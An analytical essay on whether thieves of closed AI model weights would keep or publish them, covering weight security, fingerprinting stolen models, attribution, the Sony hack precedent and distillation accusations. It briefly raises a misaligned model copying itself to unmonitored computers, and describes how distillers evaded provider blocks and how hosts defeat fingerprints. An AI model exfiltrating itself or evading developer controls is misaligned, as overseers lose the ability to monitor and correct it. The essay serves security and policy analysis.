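# Why thieves of AI models might publish them instead of keeping them secret

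## What a thief of model weights holds and what can be done with it

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence model learns in training. Developers store them as ordinary computer files, and anyone who has the files can run the model with suitable software and hardware. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and let customers use these "closed" models only through a hosted service. Someone who steals the weights of a closed model has a working copy, which they can keep secret, sell, pass to an ally, use to demand money from the developer, or put on the internet for anyone to download. Publication spreads the model furthest but brings in no money by itself, so a thief who publishes must want something else.

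### The files

A language model produces text by putting its input through a very long chain of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers in that chain after training has repeatedly adjusted them to improve the output. Companies and researchers still use a study by RAND (2024), an American research organisation, as a reference on how to protect weights. The study focuses on weights because they combine the results of everything expensive about a model: the computing power, the data, and the developer's improvements to the training process. A rival without the files would have to assemble all of that again.

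Developers of closed models seldom disclose the size of their models, but Kimi K3 gives a fair idea of the scale. It is an open-weight model, meaning that its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lets anyone download the weights. The model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which for present purposes are the weights. At two bytes each, a common format, they would fill 5.6 terabytes. Moonshot stores most of them in a coarser four-bit format, and the download is about 1.56 terabytes, according to a user's post on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. That is about four and a half bits per parameter, which is consistent with the format.

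A consumer hard drive can hold that much. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the transfer takes about three and a half hours. Training is another matter. RAND cites reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, puts the development of a closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Beside sums like these the cost of a copy is close to zero, and the thousandth copy is as cheap as the first. (Size does help the defender a little. RAND notes that terabytes of data are easier to keep watch over than something small.)

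### What else it takes to run them

According to RAND, a thief who has the files still needs two things to get a working model. One is the architecture, the plan that determines how the weights fit together. In Kimi K3, the plan has 93 layers and 896 "experts", blocks of weights of which the model uses 16 for each token (a word or piece of a word). The architecture is not much of an obstacle, though, because RAND thinks a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights, and an engineer can memorize it.

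The other is inference compute, the computing power needed to run a trained model. Each token that Kimi K3 handles passes through only 104 billion of its parameters, but the choice of experts changes from token to token, so in normal use all 2.8 trillion have to be in fast memory at once. According to the Hugging Face post, the minimum Nvidia hardware is roughly eight B300 chips, with 288 gigabytes of memory each, or sixteen of the smaller B200. Hobbyists don't have that at home, but a firm, a university or a well-funded gang could rent it. Once the hardware is in place, the cost per use is low, and RAND estimated it in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

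Software deserves more attention than RAND's list gives it. Moonshot released Kimi K3 with a technical report and three pieces of infrastructure software, according to 凤凰网科技's *Kimi K3正式开源* (2026), a Chinese news report. One of them is a fast implementation of the model's unusual attention mechanism, the part that relates each token to earlier ones. On one Nvidia chip, it ran the first stage of processing 1.72 to 2.22 times as fast as the existing public code. Moonshot also offers a small helper model that drafts tokens for the large one to check. In one test described in the Hugging Face post, this raised the speed for each user from 118 to 370 tokens per second. A thief who took only the main weights would have neither the software nor the helper model. They could still run the main model, but more slowly and at greater expense until they or somebody else made replacements.

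The weights also do not include the training data (rumoured to be more than ten terabytes for GPT-4) or the methods that turned the data into a model. The thief therefore has a finished model but lacks the means to make the next one. The developer keeps improving its own version, while the stolen copy stays the same unless the thief trains it further. The thief is also free of the filters and monitoring that a company runs around a hosted model to catch misuse.

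### Closed, open-weight, and stolen and published

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) puts the critical boundary between kinds of access at the point where the public can download the weights. While access is closed, the developer can tighten the filters, cut off a customer, monitor how people use the model or switch it off. None of these controls work once people can download the weights. They can then copy the model, retrain it, remove its safety training and pass it on, and the developer may never find out.

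If the thief keeps the weights secret, the model is somewhere between closed and open-weight. The developer has lost control of one copy, but everyone else can still use the model only through the hosted service. If the thief publishes the weights, the model becomes open-weight in every technical respect. But the developer has not decided to release it, so it lacks what would have come with that decision: a licence, documentation, supporting software, and tests of what people could do with the model after removing its safety training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says stolen weights would pose risks like those of open-weight models, but possibly without any of the mitigations. It adds that closed models are on average more capable than open-weight ones.

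### The thief's options

Stealing model weights means copying them, so the developer still has them, and the thief can keep a copy after selling them. Choosing one option therefore rules out the others less than it would with a stolen painting.

| What the thief does | Who ends up with the model | Can the thief still change course? |
|---|---|---|
| Hoards it | The developer and the thief | Yes, every other option stays open |
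| Sells it privately | Also the buyer | Partly: the thief can sell again or publish, but so can the buyer |
| Shares it with an ally | Also the ally | Partly, and secrecy now depends on the ally too |
| Demands a ransom | The developer and the thief, while the demand stands | Yes, though the developer now knows of the theft; even after payment the thief may have kept a copy |
| Publishes it | Anyone who downloads it | No |

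Much of the value of stolen weights to a thief lasts only while few others have them. A thief who keeps the weights secret retains all of this value, while one who sells them gives up some of it with each sale in exchange for money. Publishing the weights eliminates it all at once, because nobody will pay for free files, the developer has no reason to pay the thief to keep them secret, and an ally gains no advantage from a gift that its enemies have also received. The thief can still run the model, as can everyone else. RAND similarly notes that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public.

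An undecided thief has a reason to wait, because stolen weights can be published later but publication can't be undone. Publication may therefore come only after the thief has tried something else, such as selling the weights. The group that stole source code from the French company Mistral in May 2026 asked about $25,000 for it and threatened to release it free if no buyer came forward, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*.

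### Who the thieves might be

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at leading AI companies, and used their judgments to sort attackers into five levels of capacity. The first level is amateurs. The second is opportunistic professionals, which Zhang summarizes as one person who knows information security and has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment. The third is cybercrime syndicates and insiders. The fourth covers routine operations by the institutions best at cyberattacks, and the fifth covers top-priority operations by the strongest of those institutions, chiefly state agencies. Each level includes all the capacities of the ones below it. The experts agreed much more about the first three levels than about the last two.

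The scale measures attackers' resources but not their motives, which matter at least as much to whether they hoard a stolen model or publish it. RAND notes that the third level mixes hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists. An extortion gang and a hacktivist (someone who breaks into computers or leaks data for a political or moral cause) could have the same skills and budget, but the gang wants money and would publish mainly to make its next threat believable, while the hacktivist's whole purpose may be to publish. An insider could have either motive, or a grievance. A state that wants the model's abilities for itself has a reason to keep it secret, but one that wants to hurt the company that built it may not.

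Companies have since built on RAND's levels in their own safety policies. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025, which Zhang quotes, separates actors with low to medium resources from well-resourced states. It states that the first group would gain the most from a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and is unlikely to pose a serious threat of theft at RAND's third level. The claim about theft is plausible, but it is much less reassuring if a more capable thief publishes the weights, because people who could never have stolen the model would then have it.

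Other companies are vaguer. Zhang compared the policies of twelve developers and found that some describe attackers with undefined labels such as "well-resourced", while others describe no attacker at all. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, and others have made no public promise on security. The report also cites research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-resourced attackers.

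### The record so far

According to the same report, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. RAND reported in 2024 that a leading model of its time had permanently leaked in at least one case, and arguably two, but in those cases the developers had themselves given the files to outsiders.

No confirmed theft of model weights appears to have come to light since then, though several incidents in 2026 looked similar at first. Thieves took 450 repositories of source code and training data from Mistral, according to OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026), and the company said that its core systems were unaffected. TechRadar put the stolen data at about five gigabytes, roughly 1/300 the size of the Kimi K3 download and far too little to hold a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable of its time).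 When code went on sale again in September, Mistral denied a second breach, and Amir (2026), in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach*, thought the material looked a lot like May's. Anthropic accidentally exposed about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, an incident listed in OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). That code is software built around a model, whose weights are in separate files.

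Having access to a model is different from holding its weights. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that outsiders got into Mythos, an Anthropic model, in April 2026. People who reach a model on its developer's computers can use it only until the developer shuts them out, which is less than the headline's "leaked" suggests. Distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's, copies abilities without taking any files. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a huge scale, including Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3.

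There is no known case in which someone broke into a developer and published its best model. This is fairly good evidence that nobody has done it, because publication works only if other people can find the files, which makes it hard to miss. It is weak evidence that nobody has had the chance, since a state could be hoarding a stolen model now without leaving any public trace. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most intruders of that class go undetected for years.

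## The case that thieves will keep stolen models secret

Anyone who steals a frontier model is quite likely to be a state, or to have resources close to a state's, and can therefore use the model. Such a thief would lose a lot of value by publishing it, which is the starting point of the case for keeping it secret.

### What a secret copy is good for

The most valuable use of a stolen model is probably to speed up AI research. Developers use their models to help build the next ones, and may run a new model internally before releasing it. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Dave Banerjee imagines an internal OpenAI model, GPT-8, that makes AI research five times as fast. A lagging country that stole it and ran it in its own data centres would get the same speed-up, and might overtake the leaders. If the country then published the weights, it would keep the speed-up, but every competitor with enough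 chips would get it too.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) includes such a theft among its scenarios for the American government. An American developer has a model that speeds up AI research about tenfold, but wants to stop development for at least a few months because its safeguards aren't ready. A foreign power steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses them to build stronger systems, hoping to overtake the United States. Publishing the weights would undermine this plan, because the developer's American competitors, who may not have paused, would get the model too.

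Spying and weapons work give thieves a less clear reason for secrecy. Banerjee expects thieves to train away a model's safety restrictions and use it for purposes such as mass surveillance or weapons development. But a state could keep using the model for surveillance after publishing it, so these uses depend less on exclusivity than research does. The state would mainly lose the advantage of surprise. If it had been using the model to find flaws in other countries' software, for example, the owners of that software could then run the same model, find the same flaws and fix them.

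A thief can also study the copy for weaknesses, such as inputs that make the model misbehave, and try them on the hosted version, which the victim's government and companies may rely on. This works best while the developer suspects nothing. After publication, the developer would expect such attacks, and thousands of other people would be looking for the same weaknesses, some intending to report them.

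### What publication would give away

Publishing a stolen model would give the thief's other rivals a tool they could use against it. A state that steals from an American company usually has some such rivals, whether hostile neighbours, armed groups at home or criminal gangs that attack its banks.

A thief who publishes a stolen model also reveals the theft to its developer. The developer will want to know how the files got out, and if it finds the route, it will close it off and look for similar intrusions. The thief could then lose access to the developer's network. Because a stolen copy goes out of date, lasting access may be more valuable than anything the thief has taken so far.

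Banerjee suggests in a footnote that a thief might have only "one chance", because AI companies would tighten security after a theft, but adds that many chances would not be surprising either, because security is hard. Secrecy looks sensible in both cases, because a thief with one chance will want to get as much as possible out of it, and a thief with several will not want to use them up.

A smaller reason to keep a stolen model secret is that the thief can bargain with it. Wasil and colleagues observe that a government trying to contain weights that have spread may have to coordinate with everyone who has a copy. If one state holds the only stolen copy, the victim's government can threaten or negotiate with that state alone. The thief can offer something in return, such as limits on how it uses the model, but it has nothing left to trade once it publishes the weights.

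### Banerjee's list

Banerjee reports dictating the post in seven minutes and polishing it for an hour, but it covers more motives than most longer treatments of weight security. It has seven entries, although a commenter pointed out that the first two are reasons not to bother.

One claim is that a thief won't make money by selling public access to the stolen model. Banerjee's example is Russia, which lacks the chips and the economies of scale to compete with OpenAI on price. If the stolen model were better value than anything on the market, the developer could release its best model and undercut the thief. Another claim is that weights reveal little about how the developer does its research. But if the developer trained the model on internal documents, a thief might get trade secrets by asking it. One commenter doubted that this would work with current models.

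The remaining five are actual motives. Two of them, misuse without safety restrictions and early access to an unreleased model, have come up already. A thief might also sell the weights to another state, perhaps for $100 million or more, though Banerjee is sceptical of that price if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. The thief might be the model itself, if a misaligned system copied itself to computers that nobody monitors. And someone might publish the weights for ideological reasons.

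Banerjee associates this last motive with hacktivists obsessed with open source, and thinks it very unlikely that they could carry out such a theft. States could, but Banerjee thinks they are unlikely to publish a stolen model, because doing so would reveal the theft to other countries and damage the thief's diplomatic relations.

This argument needs more support than the post gives it. A theft hurts the thief in this way only if other governments believe they know who committed it. The same footnotes explain how a developer could easily recognise its own model, but a company may be certain that the files on the internet are its own and still have no idea who put them there.

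### Recognising a stolen model

A thief could disguise a stolen model by training it a little further, renaming it and releasing it as their own work. To recognize it, the developer would need a test that still works on the altered copy. Researchers use the term "fingerprint" for the feature that such a test detects.

Banerjee's suggestion is a secret passphrase. The developer trains the model to give a particular response when someone enters the phrase, and later tries the phrase on the suspect model. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, worked out a version that uses many phrases. For each one the developer takes an answer that is sensible but that the model would seldom give, choosing at random among, say, three candidates. An unrelated model then has at most one chance in three of matching any given answer. With M phrases, k candidates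 for each and m matches, the probability of a false alarm is at most

exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²).

If a suspect model gives the right answer to 20 phrases out of 20, the bound is about one in 53 million. If further training has erased 40 marks out of 100 and the other 60 still match, it is about one in 1.5 million, so the fingerprint doesn't have to survive intact. Spare phrases are also useful because each test may reveal the phrase to whoever runs the suspect model, who can then block it.

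Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 of these marks into a model with 8 billion parameters without much loss of quality. When they planted 1,024 marks and then trained the model further on a standard set of instructions, 77% of the marks survived. With 8,192 marks, over 60% survived. With an older design that used ordinary English phrases and random answers, about 9% of 1,024 marks survived.

Later results vary widely, even for one method. In *DNF* (2026), Instructional Fingerprinting, an early scheme with secret phrases, still worked every time after further training, but *KinGuard* (2026) found a version of it unreliable. *From Bits to Beliefs* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that the method's success rate fell to 70–80% on one model and to zero on two others. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), which used French chat data for the further training, found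 that the rate fell to zero on two models and to 40% on a third. A developer who planted this fingerprint could not count on it to identify the model after a theft.

Newer schemes do better by spreading out the evidence. Hong and colleagues use 192 everyday questions, each with two acceptable answers. They edit the model to change its answer to about half of them, so that the pattern of answers forms a signature. The pattern has 24 blocks, and an error-correcting code recovers the signature even if 8 of them are wrong. They recovered it every time after further training, on all three models they tried. In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) mark how a model phrases its conclusions in a subject such as mathematics or medicine. They detected these marks in all 57 combinations of model and condition, with no false alarms. The marks also passed to a second model trained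 on the first one's outputs, when only 5% of the training examples came from the marked subject.

Most of these figures come from researchers testing their own scheme against older ones, on models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, so they may overstate how well the newer methods work. They also apply only if the developer planted the marks before the theft. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) avoids that requirement by searching for prompts that reveal preferences a model already has. In tests on five base models and around 700 modified versions of them, this method recognised most of the modified versions with almost no false alarms.

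All the tests so far need only the suspect model's answers. If the thief has published the weights, the developer can also look inside, and according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) tests of that kind are markedly more reliable. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, feed 200 private test inputs through both models and record what happens at each layer: how strongly it changes what it receives, how this compares with the layer before, and how far the result has moved from the starting point. They then score the similarity of the two records. The method sorted all 98 related pairs of models and all 672 unrelated pairs correctly. It also gave scores close to the maximum for models that other teams had trained much further, for example to write code or do mathematics. An earlier method that compares the models' internal states directly,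 without following how they change, classed every one of the unrelated pairs as related. (Models that learn from similar data apparently end up with similar internal states even when nobody copied anything.)

*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compares models using only their weights, without running them. In tests on more than 110 pairs of models, the method distinguished models with a common ancestor from those that only belong to the same product line, and both from unrelated models.

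A thief who keeps a stolen model entirely private leaves the developer nothing to test. Offering the model only as a hosted service lets the developer query it, but the thief still has some protection. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, showed that a determined host can defeat most fingerprinting schemes that rely on queries. A thief who publishes the model loses this protection, because the developer can download the files and run them itself.

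An owner who recognises a stolen model may still need to convince others. Someone who chooses the secret questions and their coding after seeing a model's answers can make almost any model appear to carry their signature. Hong and colleagues therefore have the owner register a cryptographic digest of the signature and the secret settings with a trusted timestamping service beforehand. A frontier developer that did this could probably prove fairly easily that a published model was its own. Less formal evidence can also be enough. Nasery and colleagues report that public tests led to the withdrawal in 2024 of Llama3-V, which was derived from another team's open model without credit.

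This does not deter every thief. Someone who publishes to hurt the developer will usually want people to know whose model it is.

### Showing who took it

A fingerprint identifies the model but not the thief, because it is the same in every stolen copy. Fingerprinting comes closest to identifying a culprit when each copy is marked differently. Nasery and colleagues designed such a system for owners who share a model with many hosts. The owner puts each mark into a random selection of the copies, checks which marks appear in the leaked one, and picks the copy that matches best. In simulations with 2,048 copies, this nearly always identified a culprit even when three hosts pooled their copies to confuse the test, provided there were more than about 2,000 marks in total. A developer that marked the copies in its own data centres this way could learn which one the thief had taken. That would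 narrow the search to the people and machines with access to that copy, but it would not reveal who had got into the machines.

Investigators need evidence beyond the published model to identify who stole it, such as network logs, intercepted messages, informants or a careless mistake by the thief. Governments often have reasons not to make such evidence public, and a state that steals a model can publish it under a false identity.

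The nearest precedent is the American advisory on distillation. NSA, CISA and FBI named the six companies even though the companies had spread their requests over many providers and used proxy services that hid where the requests came from. The agencies were more careful about the Chinese government, writing only that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". Distillation is easier to trace than theft in one respect, because it took millions of requests to the victims' own services, going back to late 2024, whereas a thief may need to copy the weights only once.

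So attribution is possible but uncertain, and the punishment that follows may be mild. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. A government that expects retaliation may hold back on punishment even when it is sure who the thief is. Banerjee is right that exposure would harm a state, but a thief should multiply that harm by the chance of suffering it, and the result could be much smaller.

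### Weighing publication against secrecy

It is possible to put these considerations into a simple rule. The rule is this text's own illustration, and so are the numbers. A thief publishes if

wD + I + R > X + P.

| Term | Meaning | A state with large data centres |
|---|---|---|
| D | Damage to the victim | 6 |
| w | How much the thief values each unit of that damage | 0.5 |
| I | Value to a cause | 0 |
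| R | Reputation gained for later extortion | 0 |
| X | Exclusive value lost | 10 |
| P | Added expected punishment | 3 |

The left side is 0.5 × 6 = 3 and the right side is 10 + 3 = 13, so the state keeps the model secret. P covers only the punishment that publication adds, so it excludes most of the penalty if the victim would have discovered the theft and blamed the same state anyway. The rule leaves out the loss of a way back into the developer's network, which would be a further reason for secrecy.

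With these numbers, the diplomatic argument hardly matters. If the state were certain that nobody could identify it, P would be zero, and publishing would be worth 3 to it and hoarding 10. It would still hoard, because it has a use for the model. Publishing would be the better choice only if w were above about 2.2, with everything else unchanged, meaning that the state would give up more than two units of its own advantage to inflict one unit of damage.

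The main dispute is therefore over X, which will be far below 10 for many thieves. A state without large data centres can't run enough copies of the model to speed up its research much. If customers can already use the model and open-weight competitors are close behind, stealing it gives the thief little that others lack, which is why Banerjee doubts that stolen weights would fetch a high price. X also shrinks as the stolen copy ages, so a state that keeps a model secret this year might publish it next year. If X drops to 1 in the example, the comparison is 3 against 4, and the state narrowly prefers secrecy. If P also falls to 1, because the state is good at hiding or is already under every sanction its victim could impose, the comparison is 3 against 2, and the state publishes.

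The argument that thieves will keep stolen models secret assumes that they want to use them. It is weakest for a thief whose main goal is to harm the developer, for example by driving away its customers. Such a thief may never run the model, and loses nothing of value by publishing it.

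## The case that a state would publish to damage a rival company

A government might want to harm an AI developer because it sees the company as an asset of a rival state. The company's sales bring money into the rival's economy, and its models may help the rival's armed forces and intelligence services. If the government can't do much with a stolen model, it may gain more by publishing it, to make it less valuable to its owner, than by using it.

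### How giving a model to everyone can help the giver

On this argument, a state needs many chips before a secret copy of a stolen model can do much for its AI research. Ji and Pedone, in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, quote an estimate that running Kimi K3 well takes Nvidia racks costing $4 million to $6 million each. A state with only a handful of these racks would give up little advantage by publishing the model.

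A stolen model's developer loses much more if the thief publishes the model than if the thief keeps it secret, because customers can then get the same model elsewhere. Whether the thief counts that loss as a gain depends on what it wants. Scholars of international relations distinguish between absolute gains, which make a state better off than before, and relative gains, which make it better off compared with a rival. A state that cares about relative gains worries that its rival could use any advantage against it.

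Suppose that a leading country has 10 units of strength in AI and the thief has 3. The thief publishes a stolen model, which adds 2 units to every country, including the leader, whose other companies can now use the model for free. But the leader loses the 6 units that came from having the model to itself. It ends up with 6 and the thief with 5, so the gap shrinks from 7 to 1. Even if the thief had no chips and gained nothing from the model, the gap would shrink to 3. A state that cared about absolute gains alone would count only its own 2 units, which it could have had without publishing.

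A state publishes if wD + I + R > X + P. A state that is far behind might have w = 1, meaning it values a unit of damage to the company as much as a unit of benefit to itself. The damage D is again 6, the exclusive value X is 1, and the added punishment P is 3. The state has no cause to promote and isn't extorting anyone, so I and R are zero. The left side is then 6 and the right side is 4, so the state publishes.

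The result depends on the state's own computing power. As the state builds data centres, a secret copy becomes more useful, and once X rises above 3 it does better to keep the model secret. The state may also have enemies other than the leader. To account for them, add H to the right-hand side of the rule, where H is the harm the state suffers because publication helps a third country or group. All the numbers in the table are invented.

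| The state's situation | wD | X | P | H | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind, with few chips | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 against 4: publishes |
| The same state after building large data centres | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 6 against 8: hoards |
| Few chips, and a hostile neighbour that could use the model | 6 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 against 7: hoards |
| The same, but with a convincing way to blame someone else | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 against 5: publishes |

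This has an awkward implication for the United States. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, describes American efforts to stay ahead in AI as resting on two pillars, restricted access to American closed models and controls on the export of advanced chips. Export controls reduce what a rival can do with a stolen model. They therefore also reduce what it would give up by publishing one. (They may put it off stealing the model in the first place, which would matter more.)

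### Damage to a company and damage to a country

The argument is weakest where it assumes that harming a company harms its country. If someone published a stolen OpenAI model, OpenAI would lose sales, but Google, Anthropic and thousands of smaller American firms could run the model on some of the best hardware in the world. Other Americans would therefore gain part of what OpenAI lost. According to the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), nearly 200 American startups urged their government not to cut off their access to Chinese open-weight models. The ministry has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because startups benefit from free models.

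A hostile state should therefore discount the damage to the company by whatever the rest of the rival country gains. In the first row of the table, the decision changes if w falls below two thirds. At w = 0.6, the comparison is 3.6 against 4, so the state keeps the model secret.

Some of the damage does fall on the rival country as a whole, though. While a model is closed, its developer and government can decide who may use it and reserve its most dangerous abilities for organisations they trust. Publication takes that choice away and so removes the first of Chow's pillars. The more the rival depends on keeping a particular model from its enemies, the stronger the case for publishing it. The case is much weaker for a model that anyone can already use through a cheap hosted service.

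If the developer pays for its next model with earnings from the current one, a large loss of sales could slow it down for years. This is probably the most direct way that stealing from one company could narrow the gap between two countries, but the loss would also have to last.

### The attack on Sony Pictures

No state is known to have published stolen model weights. The closest precedent is the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, a California film studio, which the United States blames on North Korea.

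In late November of that year, Sony confirmed that intruders had stolen large quantities of personal and commercial data. They had also installed destructive software that disabled thousands of computers and forced the company to take its entire network offline, according to the FBI's *Update in Sony Investigation*. A group calling itself the "Guardians of Peace" claimed responsibility. It published emails, employees' personal information and unreleased Sony films online, as The Week's *FBI officially blames North Korea for Sony attack* reports.

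The group wanted to stop *The Interview*, a comedy about an attempt to assassinate the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un, and threatened cinemas that planned to show it. Sony at first gave in and cancelled the Christmas release (*US says North Korea is architect of Sony cyberattack*, 2014), but within days it released the film online and in a few hundred independent cinemas.

Sony expected to spend about $35 million on investigation and repairs in that financial year. The United States imposed sanctions on three North Korean organisations and ten individuals in January 2015, and in 2018 it charged a North Korean programmer, whom it has not been able to put on trial. These penalties added little for a country that was already among the most heavily sanctioned in the world.

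X was also close to zero. The owner of an unreleased film, like the owner of a closed model, makes money by controlling who gets it and when. North Korea had no cinema chain in which to show Sony's films and could not expect to sell them openly, so it gave up almost nothing when it destroyed their exclusive value by publishing them.

The FBI concluded that North Korea hacked Sony Pictures to inflict "significant harm on a U.S. business" and to suppress free expression. That is closer to punishment and intimidation than to an attempt to catch up with a competitor, since North Korea was not competing with Hollywood. Much of the disruption that the FBI describes also came from computers that the attack ruined, and a thief who only copies and publishes a model would do no damage of that kind.

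### Pretending to be someone else

Stealing private material and publishing it to harm its owner is called a hack-and-leak operation. States that do this often invent an activist group or a lone hacker to take the credit. The "Guardians of Peace" were one such invention, if the FBI is right. Another was Guccifer 2.0, who claimed in 2016 to be a lone Romanian hacker and released documents stolen from the Democratic National Committee, the American Democratic Party's governing body. In July 2018 American prosecutors charged twelve Russian military intelligence officers over the operation and alleged that the officers had invented Guccifer 2.0.

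An invented identity lowers P by making the state less likely to be punished. If the penalty would be 6 and the state has an even chance of being blamed, P is 3. If a convincing invented identity reduces that chance to one in six, P falls to 1, as shown in the last two rows of the table.

The cover story can work if it leaves other people in doubt, even if it doesn't fool the victim's intelligence services. On the day before the FBI's statement, many observers still thought that a disgruntled former employee might have attacked Sony, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI*. In January the FBI's director, James Comey, was still defending the conclusion against sceptics in the security industry, as Fortune (2015) reports. A government that wants its allies to join in sanctions has to persuade them first, and may have to reveal secret sources to do so. Doubt also provides an excuse for a government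 that would prefer not to retaliate.

A false identity also delays attribution. The FBI took about a month to name North Korea as responsible for the Sony Pictures hack, and the charges over Guccifer 2.0 came some twenty months after the election that the leaks were meant to influence. Someone who publishes model weights needs much less time, because people can make thousands of copies in the first few days, and identifying the publisher later doesn't remove them.

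Posing as an activist would work especially well for a state publishing a stolen model, because many people sincerely believe that powerful AI models should be open to everyone. A manifesto saying so would not look strange posted with the files, and the state could copy its arguments from real activists.

Both covers eventually failed. In the Sony case, the FBI gave three technical reasons for blaming North Korea. The software that wiped Sony's computers shared lines of code, encryption algorithms and deletion methods with earlier software written by North Korean hackers. It also contained internet addresses that had been in contact with known North Korean infrastructure. The tools resembled those used in a North Korean attack on South Korean banks and media companies in March 2013. Comey added that when the hackers emailed threats to Sony's staff, they sometimes neglected to use proxy servers,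 which hide where a message comes from.

Nearly all of this evidence came from the destruction and the threats, and a state that wanted only to publish a model would need neither. It would still have to break in, move terabytes of data out of the developer's network and upload them somewhere, and it might reuse old tools for any of these steps. Investigators might also have evidence that they never make public, as the FBI said it was withholding some to protect its sources and methods. A careful state could therefore probably hide better than North Korea did, but could not be confident of hiding from the American government.

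### Distilling a model and releasing the result

If a state wants to weaken American AI companies, its own companies can distil American models instead of stealing them, then release the resulting models as open-weight. The American companies' weights stay secret, but their customers can download a substitute. The United States says that Chinese companies have been systematically distilling American models, and Chinese companies openly release the weights of many of their own models.

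In an advisory on 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of the main American models, Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. According to the advisory, distillation was the core of how the six companies developed AI. They allegedly used a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations" to get round geographical restrictions, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk to share among teams of developers. When an American company blocked one route, software automatically switched to another. MiniMax is also supposed to have tried to trick Anthropic's Claude Code into believing that it was a MiniMax product.

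The advisory gives unusual detail about which company distilled which model. It accuses Moonshot, for example, of using a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Not all of the detail is convincing. The agencies say DeepSeek's extraction from Claude Sonnet 4.5 took place between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until the end of September 2025. The dates may be a mistake, and the discrepancy does not undermine the general accusation.

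American companies support that accusation with their own evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes groups of accounts that sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Some asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which produces good training data. Anthropic says it traced these accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI separately accused Moonshot at the end of September.

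The claim about Kimi K3 is more contentious. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, first made it in July, and Chow notes that Kratsios presented no evidence. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that AI researchers objected for the same reason. *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* (华尔街见闻) reports a reply from Randy Xia, who works at Moonshot. Xia said that Fable 5 had come out on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness world record. But Anthropic had first announced Fable 5 on 9 June, about five weeks before Kimi K3 came out. Five weeks is too short to train such a large model from scratch, but it could be long enough to use Fable's answers in the last stages of training.

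China's government has rejected the accusations without addressing their details. Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, reports that the foreign ministry attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", and that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry called the advisory groundless, but also described distillation as a common and neutral technique and said that American companies had distilled Chinese models. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, notes that the foreign ministry had not disputed the specific allegations, and neither, as far as is publicly known, had any of the companies.

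### What distillation reveals about motive

If the agencies are right, the Chinese companies were willing to break American companies' rules on a huge scale, and their government probably knew and let them. But the advisory gives a commercial motive, saying that the companies wanted to close the gap with American models and that distillation let them develop models faster and more cheaply. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek had been asking Claude for acceptable ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to prepare a product for the Chinese market by training its own models to avoid censored topics.

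The decision to release the results openly also has ordinary explanations. Open weights attract developers, some of whom later pay for the company's hosted service, and they reassure foreign customers who don't want to send their data to China. OpenAI has released open-weight models too, and this isn't generally seen as an attempt to sabotage the American AI industry. One of those models, gpt-oss-20b, is on the advisory's list of models that Moonshot distilled.

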